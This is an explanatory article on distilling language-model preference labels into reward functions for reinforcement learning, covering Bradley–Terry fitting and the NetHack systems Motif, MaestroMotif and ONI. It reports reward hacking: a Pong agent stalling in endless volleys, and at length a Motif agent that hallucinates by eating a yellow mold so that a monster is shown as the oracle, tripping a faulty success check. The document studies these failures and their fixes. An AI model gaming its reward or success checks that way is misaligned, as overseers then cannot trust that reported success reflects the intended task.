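# Vision-language models as reward annotators for reinforcement learning: how their labels are distilled into a reward function

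## How a model's labels become a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot arm's controller, learns by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that it collects more reward. The reward defines what the agent is supposed to achieve, and a useful one is often hard to write by hand. Since the early 2020s researchers have used language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text, to do part of this work. The large model labels an agent's experiences as better or worse, interesting or dull, success or failure. A much smaller network learns to turn observations into a reward that agrees with those labels, and the agent is trained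 on that reward.

### Rewards that come too rarely

An agent in training maximises its return, a sum over all the rewards still to come. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting makes early reward worth more than late reward. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and for about 0.00004 if it is 1,000 steps away. Many tasks also have terminal states, such as the goal or the agent's death, after which every reward is zero.

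The simplest task reward is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a reward is accurate and easy to define but hard to learn from, because almost everywhere it gives the training algorithm no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the policy. An untrained policy acts more or less at random. If success takes twenty correct moves in a row, each chosen from four directions, random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. All the other attempts get a reward of 0, so the reward doesn't show which of them came close to succeeding.

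The usual help is an intrinsic reward, an extra payment that guides exploration whatever the task reward pays. The agent then trains on a weighted sum,

$$\bar r(o_t)=r(o_t)+\beta\, r^{\text{int}}(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $\beta$ sets how much the extra payment counts. Designers can write the intrinsic reward themselves, for example as the distance to a goal. (One hand-written form, potential-based shaping, pays only for changes in a score assigned to states and so leaves the best policy unchanged.) But this takes knowledge of the task, and the work starts again with the next one. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes this as the normal state of robotics before large pretrained models: each task or domain had its own reward, which researchers specified by hand or learned from demonstrations, human preferences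 or examples of success.

Rewarding novelty requires no knowledge of the task, but much that is new is useless. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot at a desk, which can find plenty of novelty by hitting the desk at various speeds without ever touching the drawer. A person would go for the drawer, just as someone who picks up a key in an unfamiliar game guesses at once that it opens something. Language models learn much of this common sense from their training text.

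One way to obtain a reward is to have the language model write it as program code. Zheng and colleagues point out that this requires either the environment's source code or a detailed description of its variables, and that it is unclear how such code would handle images or free text. Using the model's labels instead avoids both problems but requires training an extra model.

### Collect, label, fit, train

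In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) set out the version of the procedure that most later systems follow or modify. They applied it to NetHack, a dungeon game that prints short messages about what just happened.

1. Collect observations. Some agent plays, well or badly, and the researchers store what it saw.
2. Label them. A language model or VLM, the annotator, reads or looks at the stored items and judges them according to a prompt.
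3. Fit a reward model. A small network learns to map an observation to a number that agrees with the labels. This is the distillation step.
4. Train the policy on the network's output, alone or together with the task reward.

The procedure predates the models that now do the labelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people as the labellers. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned a reward from their choices while the policy trained on that reward, and the contractors received new clips as the policy changed. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for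 which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons.

Two results from Christiano and colleagues are directly relevant to model annotators. In the racing game Enduro, where random exploration seldom overtakes another car, the human labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. Labels can therefore reward steps that lead to success before the task itself gives any reward. The second result came from gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which produced endless volleys. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which a policy collects high reward without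 achieving what the reward was meant to measure. It also explains why it matters whether a system keeps collecting labels during training or, like *Motif*, stops before training begins.

Researchers fit a reward model because the annotator is too slow to judge every step itself. In the runs of Zheng and colleagues, the agent took two billion steps in 19 to 20 hours, or close to 30,000 a second. Over the same period Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model running on its own GPU, labelled about 810,000 captions, or one for every 2,500 steps. At that rate, about 12 labels a second, labelling all two billion steps would have taken five and a half years. Training a small reward model alongside the policy only slowed the system from about 30,000 steps a second to 26,000.

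Labeling images with a vision-language model is slow and costs money. Sancaktar and colleagues paid $0.002 to $0.004 for each pair of images that OpenAI's GPT-4 compared, so labeling 200,000 pairs once cost $400 to $800. Each query took a little over two seconds. At the lower price, two billion queries would have cost $4 million. Querying the model directly is still practical when an agent needs few observations or when one label covers a whole episode.

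### What a label can express

A preference label records which of two items is better, or that neither is, without requiring a scale. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. In simulated robotics, a reward model trained to predict which clip was better also worked much better than one trained to predict the clips' true total reward. In Atari games, neither approach was consistently better. A preference doesn't show whether both items are good or both are bad. Annotators can also rank several items at once, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026). A ranking of five items contains ten pairwise preferences.

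A binary label records a yes-or-no judgment about a single item. Zheng and colleagues use one for whether a caption is helpful for making progress, and a success detector uses one for whether the agent has completed the task. Binary labels have a natural zero, which preferences lack, but they are coarse. Finding a few gold pieces and finding hundreds both count as helpful, so both receive a reward of 1.

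In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a VLM rates each stretch of behaviour by putting it into one of several classes. The reward model learns to reproduce these ratings through a multi-class version of the loss derived below. The method sets the boundaries between classes so that each class receives as many items as the VLM put there. The ratings therefore order groups of items but don't specify how far apart "good" and "very good" are.

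A progress label scores how far an episode or a single frame has got towards completing a stated task. *RoboReward* (2026) compares binary success labels on robot tasks with two kinds of progress label, one continuous and one on a scale from 1 to 5. Policies trained on learned progress rewards did nearly as well as policies trained on the true success signal, and the choice between the two kinds made little difference. Policies trained on a learned binary reward did significantly worse. The true signal in that experiment was also binary, so the problem must have been in learning to predict success rather than in the binary format itself. A plausible reason is that a failed episode mistakenly labelled a success earns the full reward, while a progress score that is one level too high adds only a little extra reward.

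Progress labels assume that a task has a recognisable route to completion. When progress is hard to label, *Robometer* (2026) instead uses preferences between whole trajectories. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a score taken directly from a pretrained model, without further training, is better understood as a semantic prior than as a calibrated reward. A score of 0.6 need not mean that the robot has completed 60% of the task.

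### The Bradley–Terry model

Preferences have to be converted into numbers, and nearly everyone does this the same way. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still treats the 2017 method as the standard framework. That method is built on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

Give every item $a$ a positive strength $w_a$, and suppose that $a$ wins against $b$ with probability $w_a/(w_a+w_b)$. An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. Strengths have to be positive and a reward may be any number, so write $w_a=e^{r(a)}$. Then

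$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} .$$

The odds that $a$ beats $b$ are $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$, so the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. When the items are clips rather than single observations, $r(a)$ is the sum of the rewards over the clip.

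To fit the rewards, choose the ones that make the observed labels most probable. Let $y=1$ if the annotator preferred $a$ and $y=0$ if it preferred $b$. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels, taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(a,b,y)}\Big[\,y\log P(a\succ b)+(1-y)\log P(b\succ a)\Big].$$

For one pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference $r(a)-r(b)$ is $P(a\succ b)-y$. Training raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's when the reward model gives the winner too low a probability.

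A worked example, with real NetHack messages and invented counts: suppose "The door opens" beats "It's solid stone", the message for bumping into rock, in 9 of 10 comparisons, and "You kill the newt" beats it in 4 of 5. The loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal these frequencies. The odds for the door are 9 to 1 and those for the newt 4 to 1, hence

$$r(\text{door})-r(\text{stone})=\ln 9\approx 2.20,\qquad r(\text{newt})-r(\text{stone})=\ln 4\approx 1.39 .$$

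The model can now predict how the door would fare against the newt, a pair nobody has compared. Their scores differ by $\ln 9-\ln 4=\ln\tfrac94$, which gives odds of 9 to 4, so the door should beat the newt with probability 9/13, or about 69%. In the same way, a few hundred thousand labelled pairs can order a much larger number of possible pairs, provided the annotator's choices are roughly consistent with a single scale.

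A "neither" label counts as half a win for each side. Zheng and colleagues set $y=\tfrac12$, and Klissarov and colleagues use an equivalent term, the logarithm of $\sqrt{P(a\succ b)\,P(b\succ a)}$. Such a label brings the two rewards closer together. If the annotator had also answered "neither" to ten further comparisons of door and stone, the tally would change from 9–1 to 14–6, and the door's lead in reward would shrink from 2.20 to $\ln\tfrac73\approx 0.85$.

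Christiano and colleagues let people say either that two clips were equally good, which counted as a tie, or that they could not compare them, which excluded the pair. *Motif* uses one answer for both cases, which loses a little information. This seems harmless when an empty message is compared with "It's solid stone", but if the annotator does not recognise a rare and valuable event, fitting the reward function pulls that event's reward towards the reward of whatever it was paired with.

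Annotators also make plain mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. Nine wins in 10 comparisons then imply underlying odds of 17 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so the same labels produce a fitted reward gap of $\ln 17\approx 2.83$ instead of $\ln 9\approx 2.20$.

The formula makes a deeper assumption, that the annotator compares only the rewards inside the two items. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also judge what is likely to happen next. In one of their clips, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. A comparison of summed rewards favours the first clip because only the second contains a penalty, but most people would surely choose the second.

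"The door opens" is a similar case, since opening a door is useful only for what lies behind it. Klissarov and colleagues regard this as a strength of their reward, because the agent is rewarded as soon as the door opens and does not have to work out much later which action led to the discovery. But reinforcement learning adds up these rewards as if each were an achievement, so an agent that can open the same door repeatedly may keep collecting reward without ever walking through.

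### What preferences leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every message changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. More labels do not remove this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues study this kind of ambiguity in general and show that it can persist even with infinite data. They add that it does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same policy.

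Whether adding a constant to the reward changes the ranking of policies depends on whether the agent can affect the length of an episode. If every episode lasts exactly $T$ steps, a constant $c$ adds $cT$ to the undiscounted return of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. If episodes can end early, the ranking may change completely. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. If the reward is shifted so that each step earns 1 point, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, even though preferences between segments of equal length are unchanged.

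The three NetHack messages show the same effect. If the stone message has a reward of 0, the newt message has a reward of 1.39 and the door message 2.20. None of these rewards is negative, so an agent can bump into rock until the episode ends without reducing its total reward. Subtracting the average, 1.19, changes the rewards to −1.19 for stone, 0.19 for the newt and 1.00 for the door. These rewards fit the labels exactly as well, but an agent that can find only rock now maximizes its total reward by dying quickly.

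Hand-written rewards have the same sensitivity. In an experiment in *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a simulated walker received a constant bonus for every step on which it had not fallen over. With a bonus of 0, the walker had great difficulty discovering a basic walking gait. A bonus of 1 worked best. With a bonus of 5, the walker exploited the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

Researchers have dealt with the free constant in several ways. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero and made all episodes the same length, so that a fall or lost life brought a penalty instead of ending the episode. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating every episode as continuing indefinitely after its end in a state with zero reward, which gives the reward scale a known zero.

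Klissarov and colleagues subtract the mean from the fitted reward, divide by the standard deviation, and then set every value below the median to zero. This removes noise from unreliable labels, but it also means that messages in the lower half of the ranking carry no penalty, including one about kicking a pet kitten that was among the lowest-scoring in *Motif*.

The size of the reward is also uncertain because it depends on noise in the labels. In the worked example, the gap was $\ln 9$ because one comparison in ten went the other way. If the door had been preferred in all ten, the loss would have kept falling as the gap grew, and the final gap would have depended on when training stopped. Knox and colleagues show that labels without such noise can omit information needed to choose between actions. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win or lose, losing gives a reward of $-10$, and declining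 gives 0. The gamble is worth taking if winning gives 11 but not if it gives 9, yet a noiseless annotator ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases.

Language models probably come close to this case. Klissarov and colleagues sampled their annotator at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so asking again about the same pair would rarely have changed the label. Such labels order events well but carry little information about how much better one event is than another. Dividing by the standard deviation then sets the size of the reward by convention, and the weight $\beta$ determines how large it is relative to the task reward.

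## Motif: a language model ranks NetHack messages

Motif labels on-screen messages from NetHack, a single-player dungeon crawl first released in 1987. The player must descend through more than 50 levels, find an amulet, escape with it and offer it to a god. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every attempt, so an agent can't memorise a route. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a testbed for reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives a map made of symbols, numbers such as health and dungeon depth, and any message the game is showing. It then picks one of 93 actions.

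The messages report events such as killing a monster, starving or walking into a wall, and they appear on about 10 to 20% of screens. Klissarov and colleagues used them as event captions, so their annotator needed no images.

Most researchers measure NetHack agents by the game's own score, which rises when the hero kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a deeper level. This score is an imperfect guide to good play. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, an ICLR blog post, points out that monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can gather points indefinitely on the easy early ones. Human players often kill as few monsters as they can, because a more experienced hero attracts more dangerous enemies. The post also found that no method had made significant progress towards completing the game. Motif's results all come from the early part of the game.

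### From pairs of messages to a reward model

Klissarov and colleagues collected the observations by training an existing agent to maximise the game score. They trained it from scratch ten times, for one billion steps each time, and saved 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. This produced roughly 10,000 episodes, with play ranging from very poor to fairly competent. They kept about ten million observations, without the actions or rewards, and drew 500,000 pairs from them.

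The annotator was the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it to describe what it knew about NetHack, including the goal of the game, then analyse the two messages, and finally choose the better one or neither. The default prompt also included a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. About 90% of queries produced a usable answer. When the two messages were identical, the researchers recorded "neither" without querying the model.

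Labelling took substantial compute but had to be done only once. Klissarov and colleagues, in the instructions published with their code, estimate about 72 GPU hours for 100,000 pairs. At that rate, the full set would take about 360 GPU hours.

Llama 2 could describe NetHack's history and objective. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described the game as a first-person shooter. Llama 2's reasoning about individual messages was less reliable. In one published reply, it ranked a message about a staircase and a helmet above "It's solid stone." on the grounds that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon, although the message describes a staircase leading up. In another, it interpreted "It's solid stone." as a description of the floor under the hero's feet, when the message appears after the hero bumps into rock. Both verdicts were still reasonable. A model can be wrong about many details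 and still make sound coarse comparisons, which is part of the case for asking a language model to judge events when it cannot play the game. When the researchers let the model choose the actions directly, it made no progress.

The reward model is a small convolutional network that processes a message character by character. Klissarov and colleagues fitted it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 80% of the labelled pairs and checked it on the rest. The model's only input is the message, so "You hit the gnome lord!" gets the same reward whether the hero is in perfect health or nearly dead.

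Motif discarded pairs from the best-scoring episodes, or from both the best and the worst, until about 100,000 pairs were left, and performance hardly dropped. It collapsed only when a few tens of thousands remained.

### The threshold and the count

The network's output does not go to the agent directly. After rescaling it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Klissarov and colleagues transform it into

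$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\mathbb{1}\big[r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon\big]\cdot\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} ,$$

where $r_\phi(m)$ is the rescaled output for message $m$, and $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\epsilon$ was the median of the rewards and $\beta$ was 3.

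The threshold drops the noisy lower half of the ranking and removes nearly all the negative rewards, so living longer rarely reduces the agent's total reward. This may be one reason why agents trained on this reward played to survive.

The division by $N(m)^3$ prevents the agent from living off one message. The first "The door opens" in an episode pays in full, the second pays an eighth, the third a twenty-seventh and the tenth a thousandth. Even an agent that opened and closed a door forever would collect no more than

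$$1+\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{27}+\frac{1}{64}+\dots\approx 1.20$$

times the reward for opening it once. The count goes by wording, so it also cuts the payment for a second door that leads somewhere new. Killing a gecko after killing a newt pays in full, because the game prints a different message. The agent does best by making many kinds of good things happen.

When Klissarov and colleagues set $\beta=0$, which switches the count off, the method failed. The annotator had favoured messages about armour and weapons, which a human player would pick up and use. The agent's action set did not let it use them, so it looped endlessly in search of them. The annotator's preferences suited a human player but not this agent, because a language model that never sees the action set cannot account for its limits.

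The count also limits the damage from bad labels. The message "It's a wall." has one of the highest fitted rewards, which seems to be a mistake, but the count means that walking into walls earns the full reward only once per episode. The researchers also noticed a general bias towards longer messages.

Rewarding rare messages is already a kind of novelty bonus, so the researchers tested whether the count would be enough without the language model. They gave every message the same reward of 1 and kept the rest of the method. The resulting agents were not competitive with Motif.

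### Scores and staircases

Klissarov and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train agents on the task reward, the semantic reward or a weighted sum of the two. They repeated each main experiment ten times.

On the score task, the agent trained only on the semantic reward reached a higher game score than the agent trained on the score itself, and the agent trained on the sum of the two rewards scored highest. The score-trained agent learned to hurry downstairs, since each new level brings points and fresh gold, and it met monsters it was too weak to fight. The semantic-reward agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both rewards fought well enough to go deep and collected the most gold, though it died sooner than the semantic-reward agent.

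The default prompt told the annotator to favour a high score and listed three ways of getting one, so the labels gave the agent information about the score, which makes the result less paradoxical. When the prompt left this hint out, the agent still did well on the score task, though clearly worse. The observations also came from players trained on the score, although the new agents sometimes performed twice as well as those players. The experiment does show that training directly on a measure of success can be a poor way to improve it. As the weight on the score increased, the agent trained on both rewards eventually did no better than the one trained on the score alone.

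The agents trained on the two rewards also treated the hero's pet differently. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the hero more. The score-trained agent killed its pet in 99.4% of episodes and the semantic agent in 33.4%, with large variation between runs. The default prompt didn't mention pets, so the gap reflects the annotator's knowledge of how people play.

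Three further tasks give a reward of 50 for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon, and nothing before that. The baseline for these tasks was random network distillation (RND), a novelty bonus. RND trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed, and rewards the agent wherever the prediction is poor, which is mostly in unfamiliar situations. On the second-level task, Motif learned faster but RND ended with the higher success rate, probably because finding a single staircase only requires exploring the floor, which a novelty bonus encourages.

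On the third- and fourth-level tasks, the agents trained with the task reward alone and those trained with RND never succeeded. Motif made significant progress with the semantic reward alone and more with the task reward added. In a wider comparison on the fourth-level task, some other novelty methods also made gains, but only when combined with the task reward.

### Why paying for an open door helps

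The highest-ranked messages include "You descend the stairs." and "You kill the newt!", which record achievements. They also include "The door opens.", "You find a hidden door." and "With great effort you move the boulder." Doors tend to lead to new rooms, which tend to lead to staircases.

Suppose the only reward is for reaching a staircase 200 steps beyond a door. The agent must first find the staircase by luck, then learn over many such episodes that opening the door, one of the 200 or so preceding actions, led to the reward. A novelty bonus comes sooner, when the agent sees the unfamiliar room, but the agent must still connect the bonus to opening the door, whereas Motif rewards the agent as soon as it opens the door.

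Klissarov and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory and compare them to a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. A reinforcement learning agent normally has to build that estimate from experience, but in Motif part of it comes from what the language model has already learned about what doors are for.

Unlike a value function, which depends on what this agent will do next in this dungeon, the annotator's preference depends on what usually happens. A door into an empty closet therefore earns the agent as much reward as one that leads to the stairs. Potential-based shaping would cancel that reward if the agent turned back in the doorway, but Motif does not.

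### Annotator size, wording and steering

Agents succeeded more often on the third-level task as the annotator grew from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion and then the 70-billion version. This fits the idea that the reward transfers knowledge from the annotator to the agent.

The prompt can also push the agent towards a particular style of play. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three variants, each telling the annotator to favour one kind of behaviour and never the others, and compared the resulting agents with one trained using the prompt without hints.

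| Agent | What the prompt favoured | Change in the matching measure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | collecting gold | +106% gold | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | going down the dungeon | +17% descents | 9% to 26% |
| Monster Slayer | fighting | +150% kills | 140% to 161% |

The messages that rose most in rank under each prompt help explain these numbers. For the Gold Collector, they were mostly about gold pieces, with a few about doors, presumably because gold may lie behind them. For the Monster Slayer, they were combat messages of all kinds, including "You miss the newt." and the game's request for confirmation before attacking the pet dog. Under the default prompt, messages about hurting the pet had ranked near the bottom. The instruction to favour combat, which made no exception for the pet, overrode that.

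The list for the Descender was odder and included messages about finding a hidden door, recovering from blindness, and swapping places with a pet, as well as "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." Only finding a hidden door is obviously connected to going down. Messages seldom include the hero's depth, which may be why descents rose so much less than gold and kills.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning made no significant difference on the score task. There are many ways to score points, so a reward that favours one over another lowers the score only slightly. On a task with a single narrow condition for success, rewording the prompt had a large effect on performance.

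### The hallucinated oracle

The oracle is a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels of the main dungeon. The oracle task gives a reward of 50 for getting next to the oracle and no other reward. Until Motif, only methods that learned from human demonstrations had reported meaningful progress on it. Klissarov and colleagues combined the semantic reward with the task reward and reached a success rate of about 30%.

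Then they watched the agent play. It almost never left the first level. Instead it did the following.

1. It survived for thousands of steps on the first level until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, turned up.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen.
3. The hero began to hallucinate. In this state NetHack shows monsters under the appearance of other creatures, chosen at random.
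4. The agent let a monster come close and, against its usual habit, did not attack.
5. The monster's appearance kept changing. When it happened to look like the oracle, the environment declared the task complete.

The monster is free to attack during the fourth step, but it never gets a turn, because pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearances without advancing the game's clock. The agent could stand beside the monster and press the key until it looked like the oracle. Küttler and colleagues' environment penalizes each action that takes no game time by only 0.001. NetHack has several hundred kinds of monster, so the expected total penalty is less than 1, compared with a reward of 50.

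In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro, who led the project jointly with Klissarov, explains that the environment's success check tests whether any cell around the agent contains the oracle's symbol. The check relies on what the hero perceives, so hallucination can trigger it when the oracle isn't there. D'Oro calls the behaviour wireheading, meaning that an agent tampers with its own senses or reward signal to register success.

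This error existed before Motif, but the agent trained on the task reward alone never exploited it because it never found the oracle in any form. It could not stay alive for thousands of steps, and without a first success it had no reward to learn from. The semantic reward was given for fighting and surviving, and the highly ranked messages include two in which the game offers the hero a corpse to eat. An agent that survives for a long time and eats what it kills will eventually eat a yellow mold.

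After that, the task reward dominated. In these runs it had a weight of 10 and the semantic reward had a weight of 0.1. One hallucinated oracle therefore added 500 to the total reward, while a first-time message two standard deviations above the average added 0.2, so it would take 2,500 such messages to match one hallucinated oracle.

A commenter under *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, who had spoken with the author, explained that reinforcement learning found the trick, and could do so because the semantic reward had made the agent more capable in general. The language model did not propose the trick. It only compared pairs of messages and had no information about the oracle task.

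Klissarov and colleagues use the term misalignment by composition for cases where two rewards each produce acceptable behaviour when an agent optimises them separately, but their sum does not. The description is accurate, but it makes the task reward look better than it was. Agents trained on it alone looked harmless because they were incompetent, as D'Oro more or less concedes, and it would have rewarded them for hallucinating all along. The semantic reward, which is very effective at making weak agents more capable, enabled them to reach this loophole. On this reading, a weak agent's good behaviour is poor evidence that its reward is sound.

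Two further experiments help separate the causes. The first repaired the check so that success counted only if the hero stood by the oracle and was not hallucinating. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards still solved the task, though less often than before. Doing so required going down several levels and finding the right one. The semantic reward was therefore good enough to support the intended solution, and the original agent had relied on hallucination because it was easier.

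In the second, they left the faulty check alone and reworded the annotator's prompt. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked the annotator to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. Agents trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. So the semantic reward also influenced which solution the agent settled on, through small shifts in preferences that nobody chose or could have inferred from the prompt. D'Oro concludes that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether a system of this type will behave as intended.

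Of the two remedies, only the repaired check is dependable, because the agent then gains nothing by hallucinating, whatever the prompt. The reworded prompt left the loophole open, but the agent happened not to use it.

The faulty check also makes one of the scaling results hard to interpret. Agents found the oracle much more consistently with labels from the 70-billion-parameter annotator than with those from smaller ones. But that comparison used the original task, so the improvement may only reflect agents getting better at hallucinating.

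### One reward per skill: MaestroMotif

A single reward for good play in general does not specify a task such as visiting a shop, selling something and then leaving. Motif's successor, *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025, describes five skills in a sentence or two each and fits a separate reward model to each description. The Discoverer explores a level and fights. The Descender looks for stairs down, and the Ascender looks for stairs up. The Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to identify cursed items.

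Llama 3.1 70B compared the pairs, and messages alone no longer gave it enough context. For example, "You kill the newt!" is equally good for a player going up and one going down. The researchers therefore added the hero's dungeon level and experience level to each description, along with how the observation differed from the one 100 steps earlier. Leaving out the hero's statistics cut performance to almost 30% of its full level, and leaving out the changes in them had a similar effect. The researchers also added recordings of human games to the observations to include situations that the trained agents rarely reached.

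The post-processing also changed. The threshold rose from the median to the 85th percentile, and to the 95th for the Discoverer, so that only the events most typical of a skill earn a reward. The count now covers the last 20 steps instead of the whole episode. This makes the method easier to apply where counting over a whole episode is impractical, but it weakens the protection against repetition. An event that recurs every 21 steps earns the full reward each time, so a skill can keep repeating it for reward until something switches the skill off.

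A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the Python functions that switch between skills by determining when each may start, when it must stop and which comes next. During training, this code alternated between going down and going up, and switched to the Merchant or the Worshipper when a shopkeeper or an altar was nearby. One network learned all five skills without any reward from the game, using an extra input that indicated the active skill.

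Learning the skills together was essential. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in its own episodes, most skills never learned to earn their own reward. A Merchant that starts alone in a random corridor has to learn to explore and fight before it meets a shopkeeper. In joint training, the Discoverer and the Descender improve first and take the hero to places where the Merchant can learn.

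For a new task, a person describes the goal in words and the larger model writes code to sequence the finished skills, without further training. The table compares the results with those of agents trained for several GPU-days on each task. The first three rows give success rates for reaching a place. Delphi is the level where the oracle lives, and the Gnomish Mines are a side branch of the dungeon that contains Minetown. The last three rows give average numbers of sales or items.

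| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | Task reward plus game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Sales to shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Items identified by price | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 |

The Delphi row helps interpret the oracle result, because this task requires the agent to reach a place rather than a symbol on the screen. Seeing a monster displayed as the oracle therefore doesn't help. Motif reached the level in 2% of episodes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 30%, since this version of Motif had no task reward, but it suggests how far a single semantic reward gets an agent that can't use that shortcut.

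MaestroMotif was also tested on three multi-stage tasks. In one, the hero had to discover the Gnomish Mines, get hungry, eat there and then travel to Delphi. MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8%, 7.1% and 7.9% of attempts, while every other method that takes instructions in words scored zero on all three. Code can express a rule such as "eat before leaving" with a variable and a condition, but a reward for the same rule would have to guide an agent through thousands of steps before the agent succeeded.

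Part of the advantage comes from human knowledge, since the prompt for that task explained how the side branch connects to the main dungeon and which skill finds food. But when the researchers gave Motif's annotator the same information, Motif's results stayed at 9%, 1.7% and 0% for the three places. A pairwise comparison of two moments can convey little of a plan, even if the annotator knows the plan well.

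The designers also wrote warnings into the prompts against the unwanted ways of earning the reward that they could foresee. All five skills came with the instruction to refuse "categorically" to anger the hero's god. The Merchant's description warned against stealing from shops, and the Worshipper's explained that altars were for checking items rather than for praying. The code can only combine skills the designers chose to train, so a task that needs a sixth skill needs a new description, new labels and more training.

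## ONI: labelling events while the agent trains

Motif's messages came from earlier agents trained on the game score for a billion steps, so Klissarov and colleagues already needed a useful reward to build a new one. This is a minor problem in NetHack, because the game keeps a score. If the only reward had been for finding the oracle, the earlier agents would have learned almost nothing, and the dataset would have been mostly random play on the first level.

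Zheng and colleagues designed ONI to remove this requirement. Its annotator labels messages from the agent being trained, and the reward model and the policy improve together. ONI also saves time because the policy doesn't have to wait for labelling to finish.

### Labelling in the background

ONI runs 480 copies of NetHack at once on one machine. Separate processes run the games, choose the actions and update the policy without waiting for one another. Zheng and colleagues added another process, which sends messages to a language model on a second machine and receives labels back. In the simplest versions of ONI, a message goes through the following steps.

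1. The agent encounters a message. If the message has no label yet, it goes on top of a stack.
2. The server takes the newest messages off the stack and labels them.
3. The labels go into a table, which the reward model uses as training data.
4. Meanwhile the policy goes on training with whatever labels or reward model exist at that moment.

The researchers let most observations go unlabelled, because pausing the games until the labels arrived would have slowed the whole system to the annotator's speed. Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 810,000 captions in a run, or about 0.04% of observations. Coverage was better than this figure suggests, because most screens show no message and a message that already has a label doesn't go back to the annotator. One label for "You kill the newt!", for example, covers every newt the agent kills afterwards.

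Labelling the newest messages first keeps the labels close to what the policy is doing now, but some older messages never get labelled. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for its simplicity. To guard against overfitting at the start, when the reward model has few examples, they gave it only a few updates with each new batch until 25,000 labels had arrived, which takes a little over half an hour at the average rate. After that, the reward model trains continuously.

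The agent therefore learns from a reward that keeps changing. A message that gives no reward at one moment may give the full reward an hour later because it has since been labelled. The training algorithm, a version of PPO, learns from recent play and then discards it, so the agent gets no retroactive reward for earlier occurrences of the message.

### Three ways to turn labels into reward

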